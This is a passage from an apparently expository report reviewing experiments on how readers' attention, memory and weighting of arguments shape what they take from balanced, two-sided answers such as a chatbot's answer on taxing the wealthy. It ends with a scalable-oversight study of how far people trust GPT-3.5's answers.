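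The eye-tracking results call for caution. The students returned to the two panels about 84 times in total, so a typical visit lasted less than a second, which is oddly short for reading a passage of more than 300 Chinese characters. The students may have been constantly comparing the panels, or some glances may have been assigned to the wrong panel. Ban and colleagues calibrated their eye-tracking glasses at a single point and kept no record of how accurate they were. The preference was about as large among students near the middle of the opinion scale as among those with firmer views, although only three students held strong views.

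The students spent 82% as much time on the opposing panel as on their own side's. If the share of an argument that people read falls in the same proportion, the reader who starts at 70% in the worked example would end at 74%, a modest shift in belief. The same reader ended at 79% when the opposing arguments were given half weight. Students who looked more at their own side also listed more arguments for it afterwards, with a strong correlation of 0.78, but the researchers did not ask for their opinions again after they read. They warn that longer viewing does not show that a reader accepted a claim or judged it well.

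People's reason for reading can reverse their preference for messages they agree with. Tian and colleagues describe an experiment by Coronel and others in which Americans had 30 seconds to read a political story containing two opposing frames, then had to pass it on to another person from memory. They gave more attention to the message they disagreed with, perhaps because unfamiliar or unwelcome material takes more effort to memorise. Someone who asks a chatbot about wealth taxes to prepare for a debate may read the answer differently from someone who is just curious.

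### Whether the first or the last side wins

Readers' attention to early text suggests that the side presented first should have an advantage. Psychologists have tested this by changing the order of two cases and measuring opinions, and their results conflict. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman, 2016) reviews the main findings. Lund, an early researcher, had people read arguments for and against positions on subjects such as protective tariffs and monogamy. The side they read first consistently had the larger effect, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Cromwell later found the opposite, a recency effect, on questions such as whether the US government should provide universal medical care. The second side had the larger effect when both cases were strong, but order made no difference when both were weak. Hovland and Mandell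 reviewed the early work and concluded that no general law held.

One later explanation was based on how much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. In a mock trial, the prosecution and the defence gave rival readings of an ambiguous videotaped confession. People who scored high on need for cognition tended to stay with the reading they heard first, while low scorers relied more on the later one. The proposed reason is that active thinkers form an opinion early and then discount what contradicts it, while less active thinkers decide only when asked, using whatever is freshest in their minds.

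Mozuraitis and colleagues suspected that reading skill mattered more than enjoyment of thinking. They had 32 students read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and the same number on each side about genetic engineering in food. Each student read the supporting case first on one topic and the opposing case first on the other. Each case filled one screen, and students couldn't go back to it. The researchers measured students' attitudes on a seven-point scale before and after the reading, and also tested their vocabulary and reading comprehension.

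On average, attitudes ended up about half a point more favourable when the supporting case came last. Order made a difference of about one point for students with lower verbal ability and almost none for those with higher ability. Need for cognition did not change the effect of order. These lower-ability students also remembered proportionately more of what they had read last, as one would expect if they had trouble combining the two cases. But differences in memory did not account for the differences in attitude, so that explanation remains a guess.

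The sample is very small for a claim about different kinds of reader. The format also favoured the last side, because each later argument answered an earlier one and the students could not turn back to compare them, as readers usually can when a chatbot's answer stays on the screen. Even so, the result shows why gaze alone isn't enough to judge which order is fairer, since a reader may spend most of their time on the opening case and still be swayed by the closing one.

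### Swapping the two paragraphs about taxes

OpenAI's model answer on taxing the wealthy opens with the case for an increase. If it opened with the case against instead, a grader checking the text for balance should give it the same score, since every argument would still be there at the same length.

Swapping the order of the two cases changes which side an undecided reader favours if they stop after the first paragraph. If each case has a strength of 1, as in the worked example, this reader ends 73% in favour of the tax with the original order and 27% in favour with the swapped order. A reader who finishes the answer but gives the first case half its weight, because the second is fresher, moves the other way, ending at 38% with the original order and 62% with the swapped order. A reader who reads 80% of the second paragraph and gives the first 80% of its weight ends at 50% with either order.

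The content of the arguments matters as well. The point that wealthy people may move their money abroad partly answers the claim that higher taxes raise revenue. In the original order, it works as a rebuttal. After the swap, the reader sees it before the claim it answers, and the revenue argument comes last.

Early stopping is probably a minor problem for an answer this short. It is about 135 words, and people in the webcam study read short answers quickly and had time to reread them. The risk grows if the model expands each case to several hundred words, so that the second begins below the bottom of the screen. A brief summary of both cases at the top would give readers who stop early something from each side, though one side would still have to come first.

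For AI answers, especially long ones, position bias is better supported than bias from prior opinion. It appeared when people read real chatbot output on a wide range of topics. Prior opinion clearly affected attention to party posters and to the panels on modified food, but not in the evenly split news feeds, and skilled arguers looked more at the other side. The support for position extends only to what people look at, because the order experiments gave conflicting results about which side gains in the end. None of these studies tracked people's eyes over an AI answer while randomising which side came first, so a developer who always puts the case for a proposal first cannot yet assume that the order is harmless or say which side it helps.

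## What readers understand and remember of each side

In the formula, c is the share of what someone reads that they understand and retain. If c is lower for one side, a reader who gives both sides of a balanced text the same attention will still remember less of that side. Psychologists have often found that readers tend to understand and remember a text better when it agrees with what they already believe, which researchers call the text-belief consistency effect. A week after reading OpenAI's answer on taxes, a supporter of the tax might recall three reasons for it but only one against it.

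Most of the evidence comes from university students who read long texts about scientific disputes, and some studies find no effect. Explaining the effect helps predict when it should appear and what might reduce it.

### How readers check claims against their beliefs

As people read, they build a mental picture of the situation the text describes, which psychologists call a situation model. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, describe three largely effortless processes behind it. The words bring related knowledge and beliefs to mind, the reader connects the new information with them, and the reader checks whether the two are consistent (validation).

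Readers use opinions as well as facts for this check. Someone who believes that wealth taxes drive money abroad may stumble over the statement that such taxes raise revenue, much as they would over a wrong date. This can happen even when they aren't defending their opinion, because the check is part of ordinary comprehension.

Tobias Richter and Johanna Maier built a two-step account of biased memory on this idea. The first step is a routine check, in which readers judge a claim's plausibility without meaning to, largely from their own beliefs. They put more effort into claims that seem plausible and are more likely to add them to the situation model. When a claim seems implausible, they notice the conflict but usually read on, and they remember less of the claim. In the second step, they may deliberately try to resolve the conflict by rereading the claim, searching their memory or comparing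 the reasons on each side. This is tiring, so they do it only if they have noticed the conflict and are able and motivated to resolve it. The second step should leave them with a more balanced memory than the one-sided one they would have after the routine check alone.

Abendroth and Richter looked for signs of the routine check in four online experiments in Germany. They used single-sentence claims, some true and some false, that each favoured one side of a disputed issue, such as biofuels or vegan diets for children. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet the country's whole demand for fuel. In three of the experiments, participants had to decide quickly whether each claim was true.

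| Type of claim | Judged true by 73 students | Judged true by 50 online workers | Judged true by 226 online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, agrees with the reader's view | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| True, conflicts with it | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| False, agrees with it | 56% | 60% | 47% |
| False, conflicts with it | 37% | 29% | 31% |

In the two smaller experiments, a claim's agreement with a person's views raised acceptance about as much as its truth did. In the largest, agreement added 16 to 18 percentage points and truth added 31 to 33. People's views therefore strongly influenced what they accepted, but didn't override what they knew. Participants in the largest experiment correctly answered an average of 30 out of 40 factual questions about the claims.

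People who are asked to judge truth may think about it deliberately, so Abendroth and Richter also used a task in which truth was irrelevant. Each claim appeared one word at a time, and participants only had to say whether the last word was blue. If they answered "yes" more slowly after a claim that was false or that they disagreed with, they had probably checked it without being asked to. Among 84 people, "yes" answers took about 50 milliseconds longer after false claims than after true ones, and about 26 milliseconds longer after claims that conflicted with the person's views.

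The delay for conflicting claims did not recur among the 226 people in the last experiment, but a more specific pattern did. False claims slowed people's answers more than true ones when the claims conflicted with their views, while truth made no significant difference when the claims agreed with their views. People may use less of their knowledge to check a statement they already like. The pattern was very small and only just statistically significant both times. Abendroth and Richter did not measure comprehension or memory, so their results support the idea of a fast check but do not show that it causes people to remember less of the other side.

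### Why slow reading is hard to interpret

If readers check claims as they go, unwelcome ones should slow them down. But slow reading, like a long look, can mean interest, difficulty or the search for a reply. The reason matters for memory, because readers who find an argument difficult might remember it only vaguely, while those who compose a reply might remember it well.

Theories make opposite predictions about how much attention readers give to arguments they disagree with. If selective exposure also operates within a text, readers should give these arguments less attention. Edwards and Smith's disconfirmation model predicts more attention, because people accept agreeable arguments at face value but search their memory for reasons to reject opposing ones. *Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics* (Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor, 2013) notes that older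 studies of attitudes found only a small and inconsistent memory advantage for agreeable arguments. One proposed reason is the effort readers put into resisting the other side.

Wolfe and colleagues measured reading times and memory in the same people. In their first experiment, 150 American students each read two texts of about 1,800 to 1,900 words, one on whether all species share a common ancestor and one on whether television violence causes real violence. Each text argued for one side but mentioned some opposing evidence. Students saw one sentence at a time and pressed a key to continue. Other students had rated how strongly each sentence supported or refuted the claim, so the researchers could estimate how much a sentence's stance slowed readers, apart from other factors such as its length.

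Students' beliefs reliably affected their reading speed in the texts on evolution but not in those on television. In the evolution texts, students slowed by about 350 milliseconds for each point of opposition between a sentence and their belief, on a nine-point scale, and by about 170 milliseconds for each point of support. On both topics, students slowed more for sentences that opposed the text's position than for sentences that supported it. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that students were trying to form a balanced picture, or that a counterargument in a one-sided text confused them.

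Students then recalled as much as they could of one section from each text. Those who agreed with a text remembered no more of it than those who disagreed. But the test was too hard to reveal much. Each section had at least 14 sentences, and students recalled only two or three clauses from the section on evolution and about one from the section on television.

The second experiment gives better evidence about memory. In it, 141 students read a one-sided text about television violence, then a neutral text about the same research, and had to summarise only the neutral one. Half wrote the summary ten minutes after reading and half two days later. Material from the one-sided text appeared in the summaries, and the amount increased with the delay but did not depend on whether students had agreed with that text. The average number of general statements that echoed the one-sided text rose from 0.58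 after ten minutes to 1.23 after two days, while the average number of specific points from the neutral text fell from 4.73 to 2.83.

A user who reads a balanced answer about taxes shortly after a partisan article might, a few days later, remember the answer as more partisan than it was. This bias would come from the article, not from the user's prior beliefs. Students who said they based their view on evidence wrote less biased summaries than those who based it on feeling, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

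### One block per side or alternating sides

The order in which people read the two sides can change how much of each they use later. Maier, Richter and Britt (2018), in *Cognitive processes underlying the text-belief consistency effect*, tested this with 41 psychology students in Germany. On each of two topics, the causes of global warming and the value of vaccination, students read two texts for each side. Each text was about 600 words long and contained four arguments, each a claim followed by several sentences of reasons. On one topic, students read both texts for one side before the two for the other (blocked presentation). On the other topic, two weeks earlier or later, they switched sides after each text (alternating presentation).

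After reading the four texts, students wrote an essay giving their own view of the question. The researchers asked them to include as many arguments as possible, even ones against that view, and then counted how many of the eight arguments from each side appeared.

| Order of texts | Arguments from own side | Arguments from the other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2.96 | 1.56 | 4.52 |
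| Alternating | 2.25 | 1.62 | 3.87 |

With blocked texts, students used about half as many arguments from the other side as from their own, and with alternating texts they used nearly three quarters as many. This is an improvement if the aim is equal understanding of both sides, but almost all of it came from students using fewer arguments from their own side. They used only slightly more from the other side, and fewer overall.

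Suppose the eight arguments on each side have a combined strength of 1, and students remember only what they write down and weigh all of it fairly. The gap would then move the reader who starts at 70% to about 74% after blocked texts and 72% after alternating ones. The shift is small because students used so few arguments from either side.

Essays test memory imperfectly, because students may leave out arguments they remember but reject. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a personal view could have widened the gap. They also asked comprehension questions after each text, mainly to check that students were reading properly, and accuracy did not differ significantly with belief or order. Part of the gap in the essays may therefore reflect what students chose to write.

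The effect also appears outside essays. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Maier and Richter in which readers judged test sentences that included inferences from the texts. Readers understood the side they agreed with better, but only when the texts were grouped by side. Wolfe and colleagues add that when an opposing text came first, the same readers remembered the explicit content of opposing texts better than that of texts they agreed with. Readers can apparently remember the explicit content of an argument without working out what it implies.

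All the students whose data Maier and colleagues analysed leaned towards human-caused warming and the benefits of vaccination. Too few leaned the other way to form a comparison group. The students may have written more about the positions they favoured because they already knew more arguments for them, although a separate group had rated the texts on both sides as equally plausible and easy to understand. The finding about order is more secure, because prior knowledge couldn't easily explain why the gap between the two sides narrowed when the texts alternated between them.

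Eye-tracking suggested that students with strong views spent longer rereading parts of a sentence before moving on when it opposed their view, at about 65 milliseconds per word compared with 57 for sentences they agreed with. The difference adds up to roughly half a second over a paragraph as long as the case against in the taxes answer. Students with weaker views showed no difference. Among those with strong views, the extra rereading occurred only when the texts were blocked.

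When the sides alternated, students were instead more likely to return to opposing sentences after they had moved on. Maier and colleagues interpret the quick rereading as a stumble and the later returns as attempts to resolve a conflict, in line with the two-step account. They concede that the quick rereading could also mean that a reader is working to take in the point.

Students who often looked back wrote balanced essays after reading alternating texts, whereas those who rarely looked back favoured their own side whatever the order of the texts. Alternation may make the conflict easier to notice, but readers still have to examine it. The students chose whether to look back, so those who did it often may simply have been more careful readers.

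### Reading from the other side's point of view

Giving readers a reason to care about the opposing case can also reduce the gap. *The Text-Belief Consistency Effect Among Recent Upper Secondary Graduates* (Giménez-Salvador, Máñez and Cerdán, 2024) reviews a 2023 eye-tracking experiment that asked students to read from a particular viewpoint. The viewpoint matched the student's own belief in one session and opposed it in another, on a different topic. The texts were presented in blocks, not alternated, so alternation could not explain any improvement.

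When students read from a viewpoint like their own, they correctly judged 88% of test sentences about their own side's arguments and 82% of those about the other side's. When they read from the opposing viewpoint, they did slightly worse on their own side's arguments (84%) and slightly better on the other side's (85%). Their eye movements changed in a similar way. They spent longer looking back at claims they agreed with than at those they disagreed with when reading from a matching viewpoint, but divided this time evenly when reading from the opposing one.

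The experiment had usable data from only 27 students, and some found it hard to read from the viewpoint they were assigned. In 12 of the 54 sessions, students admitted that they had not done so, and in nine of those they had read from their own viewpoint. The researchers reclassified these sessions according to how students said they had read, so the comparison doesn't rest entirely on random assignment.

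Chatbot users who are merely curious may have no reason to study the opposing case, unlike those preparing for a debate, and could learn less from the same text. The chatbot could invite them to explain the issue as someone on the other side would, but the students' difficulty suggests that many would ignore the invitation.

### A study that found no bias

Giménez-Salvador and colleagues expected to find the usual bias among students who had just left school in Spain, but did not. The 17 participants were female first-year trainee teachers with an average age of 18. They read four English texts of about 220 words each, two for and two against schools setting homework, while an eye-tracker recorded how long they spent on 20 sentences that contained arguments. They then wrote an essay on whether homework is useful, without access to the texts.

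Prior belief did not significantly change how students divided their reading time between the two sides, whether they were reading a sentence for the first time or returning to it. Students who favoured homework more strongly spent longer on their first reading of arguments against it, as the two-step account predicts. But they also tended to spend longer on arguments in favour, so they may have been slower readers in general. In the essays, the number of arguments for homework minus the number against averaged −0.35, on a scale from −10 to 10, and students' prior beliefs did not significantly predict this difference.

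The group was balanced on average, but individual scores ranged from −5 to 5, so some students wrote clearly one-sided essays that cancelled each other out. The better test is whether essays leaned towards what their writers already believed. The correlation between belief and essay was 0.225, which is in the expected direction but far from significant. With 17 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6, so the study rules out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

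Weak prior beliefs could also explain the result. Students averaged 3.42 on a scale from 1 (completely against homework) to 5 (completely in favour), close to neutral. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only students with strong views spent longer rereading sentences that opposed those views. If the effect depends on strong beliefs, these students' views on homework may have been too weak to produce it. But an earlier study did find the effect with longer versions of the same texts, so the topic can produce it in some readers.

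The task may also have encouraged balance. Students knew the essay question before they read, and knew they would have to base their conclusions on the texts. Giménez-Salvador and colleagues cite an experiment by Stadtler and others in which students wrote two-sided essays if their task was to write an argument, but not if it was to write a summary or list keywords. At the start, Maier and colleagues told their students only that they would read four texts.

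The order of the texts may be another reason. Giménez-Salvador and colleagues randomised it, and only a third of the possible orders put both texts for one side before both texts for the other. In the rest, the sides alternated fully or partly, which would tend to narrow the gap if Maier and colleagues are right.

Reading in a second language is a less likely explanation, because it should have left students with less mental capacity for resolving conflicts and so made the bias worse. The equipment's software also could not separate out the quick rereading within sentences that had revealed a difference in the German experiment. Finally, the students may really have been good at handling conflicting texts. Giménez-Salvador and colleagues suggest that recent changes to the Spanish curriculum could have helped, but did not test this.

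The null result suggests that biased memory isn't inevitable, but the sample was too small and too many conditions differed for it to overturn the earlier findings. People with mild views who have a reason to consider both sides may need little help from the layout, and this probably describes many chatbot users on many topics.

### What this suggests for the layout of an answer

OpenAI's answer on taxes gives each side one paragraph. An alternating version would pair the arguments by issue. It could say that higher taxes can pay for services such as healthcare, and then that the wealthy may move their money to countries that tax them less. It could then set the benefits for people on lower incomes against the risk to investment and growth. A reader who agrees with one argument would read the opposing one while the first is still fresh.

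Maier and colleagues found some support for this layout, but they alternated whole texts rather than single points. They mention that Wiley found a similar benefit with individual arguments, which is closer to what a chatbot would do. Neither experiment used AI answers.

Pairing also has drawbacks. Some arguments have no natural partner. The taxes answer includes the view that people who can afford more should pay more, and nothing in the case against replies to it directly. A model that had to fill every gap might invent a weak reply, which would make the text less balanced. One side also has to come second on each issue, and if it is always the same side, the answer may read as a series of rebuttals. The model could vary the order, though the experiments on order and attitudes don't show whether the first or second position has more influence. And if alternation works mainly by reducing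 what people retain of their own side, as the essay counts suggest, a user who wanted to learn as much as possible might be better off with each side in its own block.

The gain probably depends on length. Students in the German experiment read about 2,400 words on each topic, and those in the blocked condition read about 1,200 words on one side before starting the other. The Spanish students read less, but still nearly 900 words. The taxes answer is short enough that readers have little time to forget the first side's case and can easily glance back at it. Layout should matter more when a user asks for a detailed report with several arguments on each side.

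Simpler wording may not help the side a reader disagrees with. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) gave 43 students easy and difficult texts of about 240 words on the causes of climate change. All the students strongly believed that humans were the main cause. Easy wording made them more likely to accept claims that fitted this belief, but not claims that conflicted with it. This result concerns agreement, not memory, but it means that a model that explains both sides of a dispute in equally plain language could still give an advantage to the side the user already favours.

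## How readers weigh the two sides

A reader who remembers both cases in a balanced answer still has to decide how much each argument counts. The log-odds formula represents this as w, the weight a reader gives an argument compared with the weight it deserves. People often judge evidence as stronger when it supports what they already think, which psychologists call biased assimilation. A supporter of taxing the wealthy might accept that such taxes raise revenue but dismiss the warning about capital flight, while an opponent does the reverse. If the bias is strong enough, a balanced answer could leave both of them surer of their views.

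### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, and which finding came first.

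Students first saw only a study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Next, they read about the study's method and criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining those ratings, and rated their change of view again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

In 2014 the political scientists Guess and Coppock gave the same task, with lightly updated materials, to 118 people recruited online and got very similar results (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2018).

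| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, but this doesn't mean people were easily impressed by that study. The opponents in 1979 rated the study that agreed with them at about zero and the other one much lower. Each method was paired equally often with each finding, so a difference in the quality of the methods can't explain the gap.

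Both groups also reported moving further apart. In 1979 the split was small when students had seen only the results (+0.6 for supporters and −0.5 for opponents), and both groups reported moving towards whatever each study had found. After they read the methods and criticisms, the split grew to +1.5 and −1.7, and supporters said that even the study that contradicted them had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty. In 2014 the split was already as wide after the results alone, and the details did not increase it. The idea that caveats give readers the means to reject unwelcome findings therefore rests on the 48 students in the 1979 study. If it is right, it is a problem for a chatbot that is supposed to be candid about uncertainty.

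### Reported change and measured change

The students estimated their own change of view, which they could do accurately only if they remembered what they had thought before. A student who had just written an essay criticising a study might also have used the scale to show how strongly they held their view rather than how far it had moved. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the same question about the death penalty before and after the reading and subtracting one answer from the other.

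Whether a study finds polarisation depends heavily on how it measures attitude change. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and people who showed more of it also reported more change in their attitudes. On capital punishment, the reported changes showed polarisation. But the online appendix to the published version of Guess and Coppock's paper, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), lists Miller and colleagues among several teams that repeated the 1979 experiment, and reports that no repeat using before-and-after measurement has found polarisation.

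Some people probably become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted a change as polarisation only if someone moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, not from neutral to moderate. They found that this occurred after mixed evidence, but infrequently. A few such people could easily go unnoticed in a group average.

Guess and Coppock also pointed out that the 1979 experiment had no comparison group, because everyone in it read the same mixed evidence. Even an accurately measured change could therefore have come from writing the essays or from thinking about the death penalty for a while.

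### How evidence moves each side

To measure the effect of the evidence itself, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different pairs of reports on the death penalty. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, found that it increased crime, or was inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives a corrected count of 686 participants, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents of the death penalty. Everyone answered the same questions on seven-point scales before and after reading the reports.

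People who read two reports in favour of deterrence believed in it more afterwards than people who read two reports against it. The difference was about one point for supporters and opponents alike. Attitudes to the punishment itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

The condition most like a balanced answer gave readers one report on each side. Compared with two inconclusive reports, the mixed pair raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. If mixed evidence polarised people, the opponents' belief should have fallen. Only the opponents' rise was statistically significant, and the comparison group had read two inconclusive reports rather than nothing. Still, the 118 people in the mixed condition were the same people who reported moving apart in the table above.

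In a second experiment, all but 93 of the 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. The third took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. About two thirds of them saw a graph of evidence for or against gun control, and the rest saw no evidence. Across all three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how evidence moved supporters or opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Eleven of the 24 were statistically significant. These estimates are averages, so some people may have moved the other way.

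Readers can move in the direction of the evidence and still be biased. The two readers in the earlier worked example, who gave opposing arguments half weight, moved toward the side each argument supported but still ended up further apart, because agreeable arguments moved them more. A better test is whether evidence for a person's own side has a larger effect than evidence against it. The next table arranges Guess and Coppock's estimates for this comparison.

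| What the question measured | Group | Shift caused by agreeing evidence | Shift caused by opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | Supporters | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| | Opponents | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Support for the death penalty | Supporters | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| | Opponents | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Preferred minimum wage | Supporters | $1.40 | $1.70 |
| | Opponents | $0.70 | $0.60 |
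| Support for raising the minimum wage | Supporters | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| | Opponents | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The death penalty figures show the effect of roughly one extra report on one side. The minimum wage figures compare two videos on one side with one on each side. All the shifts were in the direction of the evidence, and in seven of the eight rows the opposing evidence had the larger effect.

This doesn't show that people gave opposing evidence extra weight. Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Supporters of a higher minimum wage were already near the top of the seven-point scale and had little room to move up. Evidence for people's own side may also be less new to them, as in Banisch and Shamon's model. But if people had ignored evidence they rated as unconvincing, the last column should be close to zero.

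Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, uses many such experiments to make a general claim about how information affects people. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock concedes is easy to disprove. The weak form is that information does not move one group towards the position it supports and another group away from it, and none of the experiments Coppock reports contradicts this. The effects are usually small, around five percentage points, and after ten days they shrink to between a third and a half of their original size.

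In one of Coppock's examples, some of the 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals read a newspaper article by Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax, and the rest did not. Among the online workers, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among the professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Democrats moved towards Paul's position only about half as far as Republicans did, as the formula predicts for readers who give opposing arguments half weight. An answer that paired this article with an equally strong one from the other side could therefore still push the parties apart.

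The senator's name may have contributed to the difference. Coppock distinguishes arguments from group cues, which tell people who supports a policy, and accepts that these cues can move people in opposite directions. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. OpenAI's answer on taxes names no party. An answer that labelled each paragraph with a party might be just as balanced but divide readers more.

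Of the two 1979 findings, the unequal ratings have held up much better than the polarisation. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people examined arguments against their beliefs for longer, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people also favoured arguments they agreed with on affirmative action and gun control. It reported polarisation too, but participants in that part of the research chose which sources to read and tended to pick those they agreed with, so their views may simply have followed what they read.

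A developer who asked users to rate the arguments in a balanced answer would therefore probably find a large bias, and could easily overestimate its effect on their beliefs. People can call an argument weak and still shift their views in response to it. But the gap between opposing groups stays the same if both shift equally in the same direction, for example if both become five points more favourable to a tax.

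### Whether unequal weighting is a mistake

Readers can reasonably doubt a study because its result is surprising. If a kitchen thermometer reads 60 degrees in boiling water, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) notes that not every bias in how people interpret research breaks the rules of good reasoning.

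In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that advanced science students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, also judged research reports to be of higher quality when the results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as overall method quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. That makes some sense, because a surprising result suggests that something went wrong without showing what. Koehler argued that Bayes' rule could justify the pattern, though he also gave reasons against doing science that way.

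The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and thinks that any given study has an even chance of being reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. If a study finds no deterrence, either it is reliable and the reader is probably wrong, or it is unreliable. By the reader's own estimates, a reliable study would find no deterrence only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), whereas an unreliable one would do so half the time. The reader should therefore revise the chance that the study is reliable to

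(0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 26%

If the same study had found deterrence, the reader should have put that chance at 62%. Someone who is 90% sure there is no deterrence should give the opposite ratings. Two people can therefore reason perfectly and still show the unequal ratings that Lord and colleagues found.

But they should not polarise. Before seeing the result, the reader thinks a study has a 30% chance of finding no deterrence if deterrence is real, and a 70% chance if it is not. The weight of that finding is the logarithm of 0.3/0.7, or −0.85. It is the same for everyone who shares these assumptions about studies, whatever they believe about the death penalty. A reader who is 90% sure that deterrence is real should drop to 79%. A study with the opposite finding has a weight of +0.85, so a reader who sees both should end up back at 90%. This matches Guess and Coppock's results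 fairly well, since the groups' ratings differed sharply but their beliefs moved in parallel.

The reader makes a mistake if they use the lowered rating to discount the finding. Suppose they rate the unwelcome study only 26% likely to be reliable, then update their belief as if they had known that figure all along. The study's weight falls from −0.85 to −0.43. The welcome study, now rated 62% likely to be reliable, gets +1.09 instead of +0.85. Together the two studies raise the reader's belief from 90% to about 95%, and they lower the belief of a reader who started at 10% to about 5%. The reader has counted the prior belief twice, once as the starting point and again in the weight of each study.

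Readers can test their own fairness by asking whether they would make the same complaint about a study if it had found the opposite. If they would, discounting the study for its small sample does not count their prior twice.

Bayes' rule can also sometimes justify real polarisation. If two people agree on how likely a finding would be under each answer, it has to move them both in the same direction. But they can move apart if they disagree about something else that changes what the finding means. Suppose prosecutions for tax evasion rise after a tax increase. Someone who believes the government has hired more inspectors may take this as a sign that the tax is being collected properly, while someone who believes enforcement has not changed may take it as a sign that more people are cheating. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out which relationships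 between beliefs and evidence allow this, and reports an experiment in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicted.

A weakness of the Bayesian defence is that it can excuse almost any response to evidence. Guess and Coppock point out that Bayesian reasoning is compatible with a wide range of responses, even with people's views moving against the evidence, because it doesn't specify what people should assume about how the evidence came about. To call a particular reader rational, a researcher would need to know whether that reader's assumptions were reasonable.

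So low ratings for the other side don't by themselves show someone measuring balanced uptake that a reader has gone wrong. The taxes answer contains no figures or sources, so readers have little besides their prior beliefs to help them judge whether the rich would move their money. If the answer described the evidence behind each claim, readers could weigh that too.

### Arguments for both answers from an AI model

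On factual questions, researchers can check whether seeing both sides helps people reach the truth. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Someone who expects a model to be right may accept its mistakes, and seeing arguments for both answers might counteract that.

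The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most people had to rely on the AI. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then talked to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has long since been replaced, and gave their probabilities again. They had heard that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

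People tended to move towards the model's answer. Reading the arguments for both sides first reduced this shift by about a third, from 1.60 to 1.07 in log odds. Someone starting at 50% would end at 74% instead of 83%.

Reading both arguments did not clearly make people more accurate. People who read both chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on their first guesses. Either group could have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

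The two-sided arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. On those questions, people who had read them were clearly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the model was right. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. In 72 cases a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong, but in 20 of them the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation.

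If the arguments had helped people tell good answers from bad ones, they should have weakened the model's influence mainly where it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues predicted this pattern but found no significant evidence of it. The arguments may just have made people more doubtful in general.

General doubt can make readers' forecasts less accurate when the model is usually right. People who had read both arguments made worse probability forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater confidence in a model that was correct three times out of four. With a less reliable model, the result might have been reversed.

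A source that is right 75% of the time should get a weight of 1.10, which is almost exactly the average shift among people who read both arguments. By that standard, they trusted the model about the right amount and the others trusted it too much, yet the people who read both arguments made worse forecasts. The average shift can look right even when many individuals move too far, too little or in the wrong direction, so a developer who checked only the average would miss these errors.

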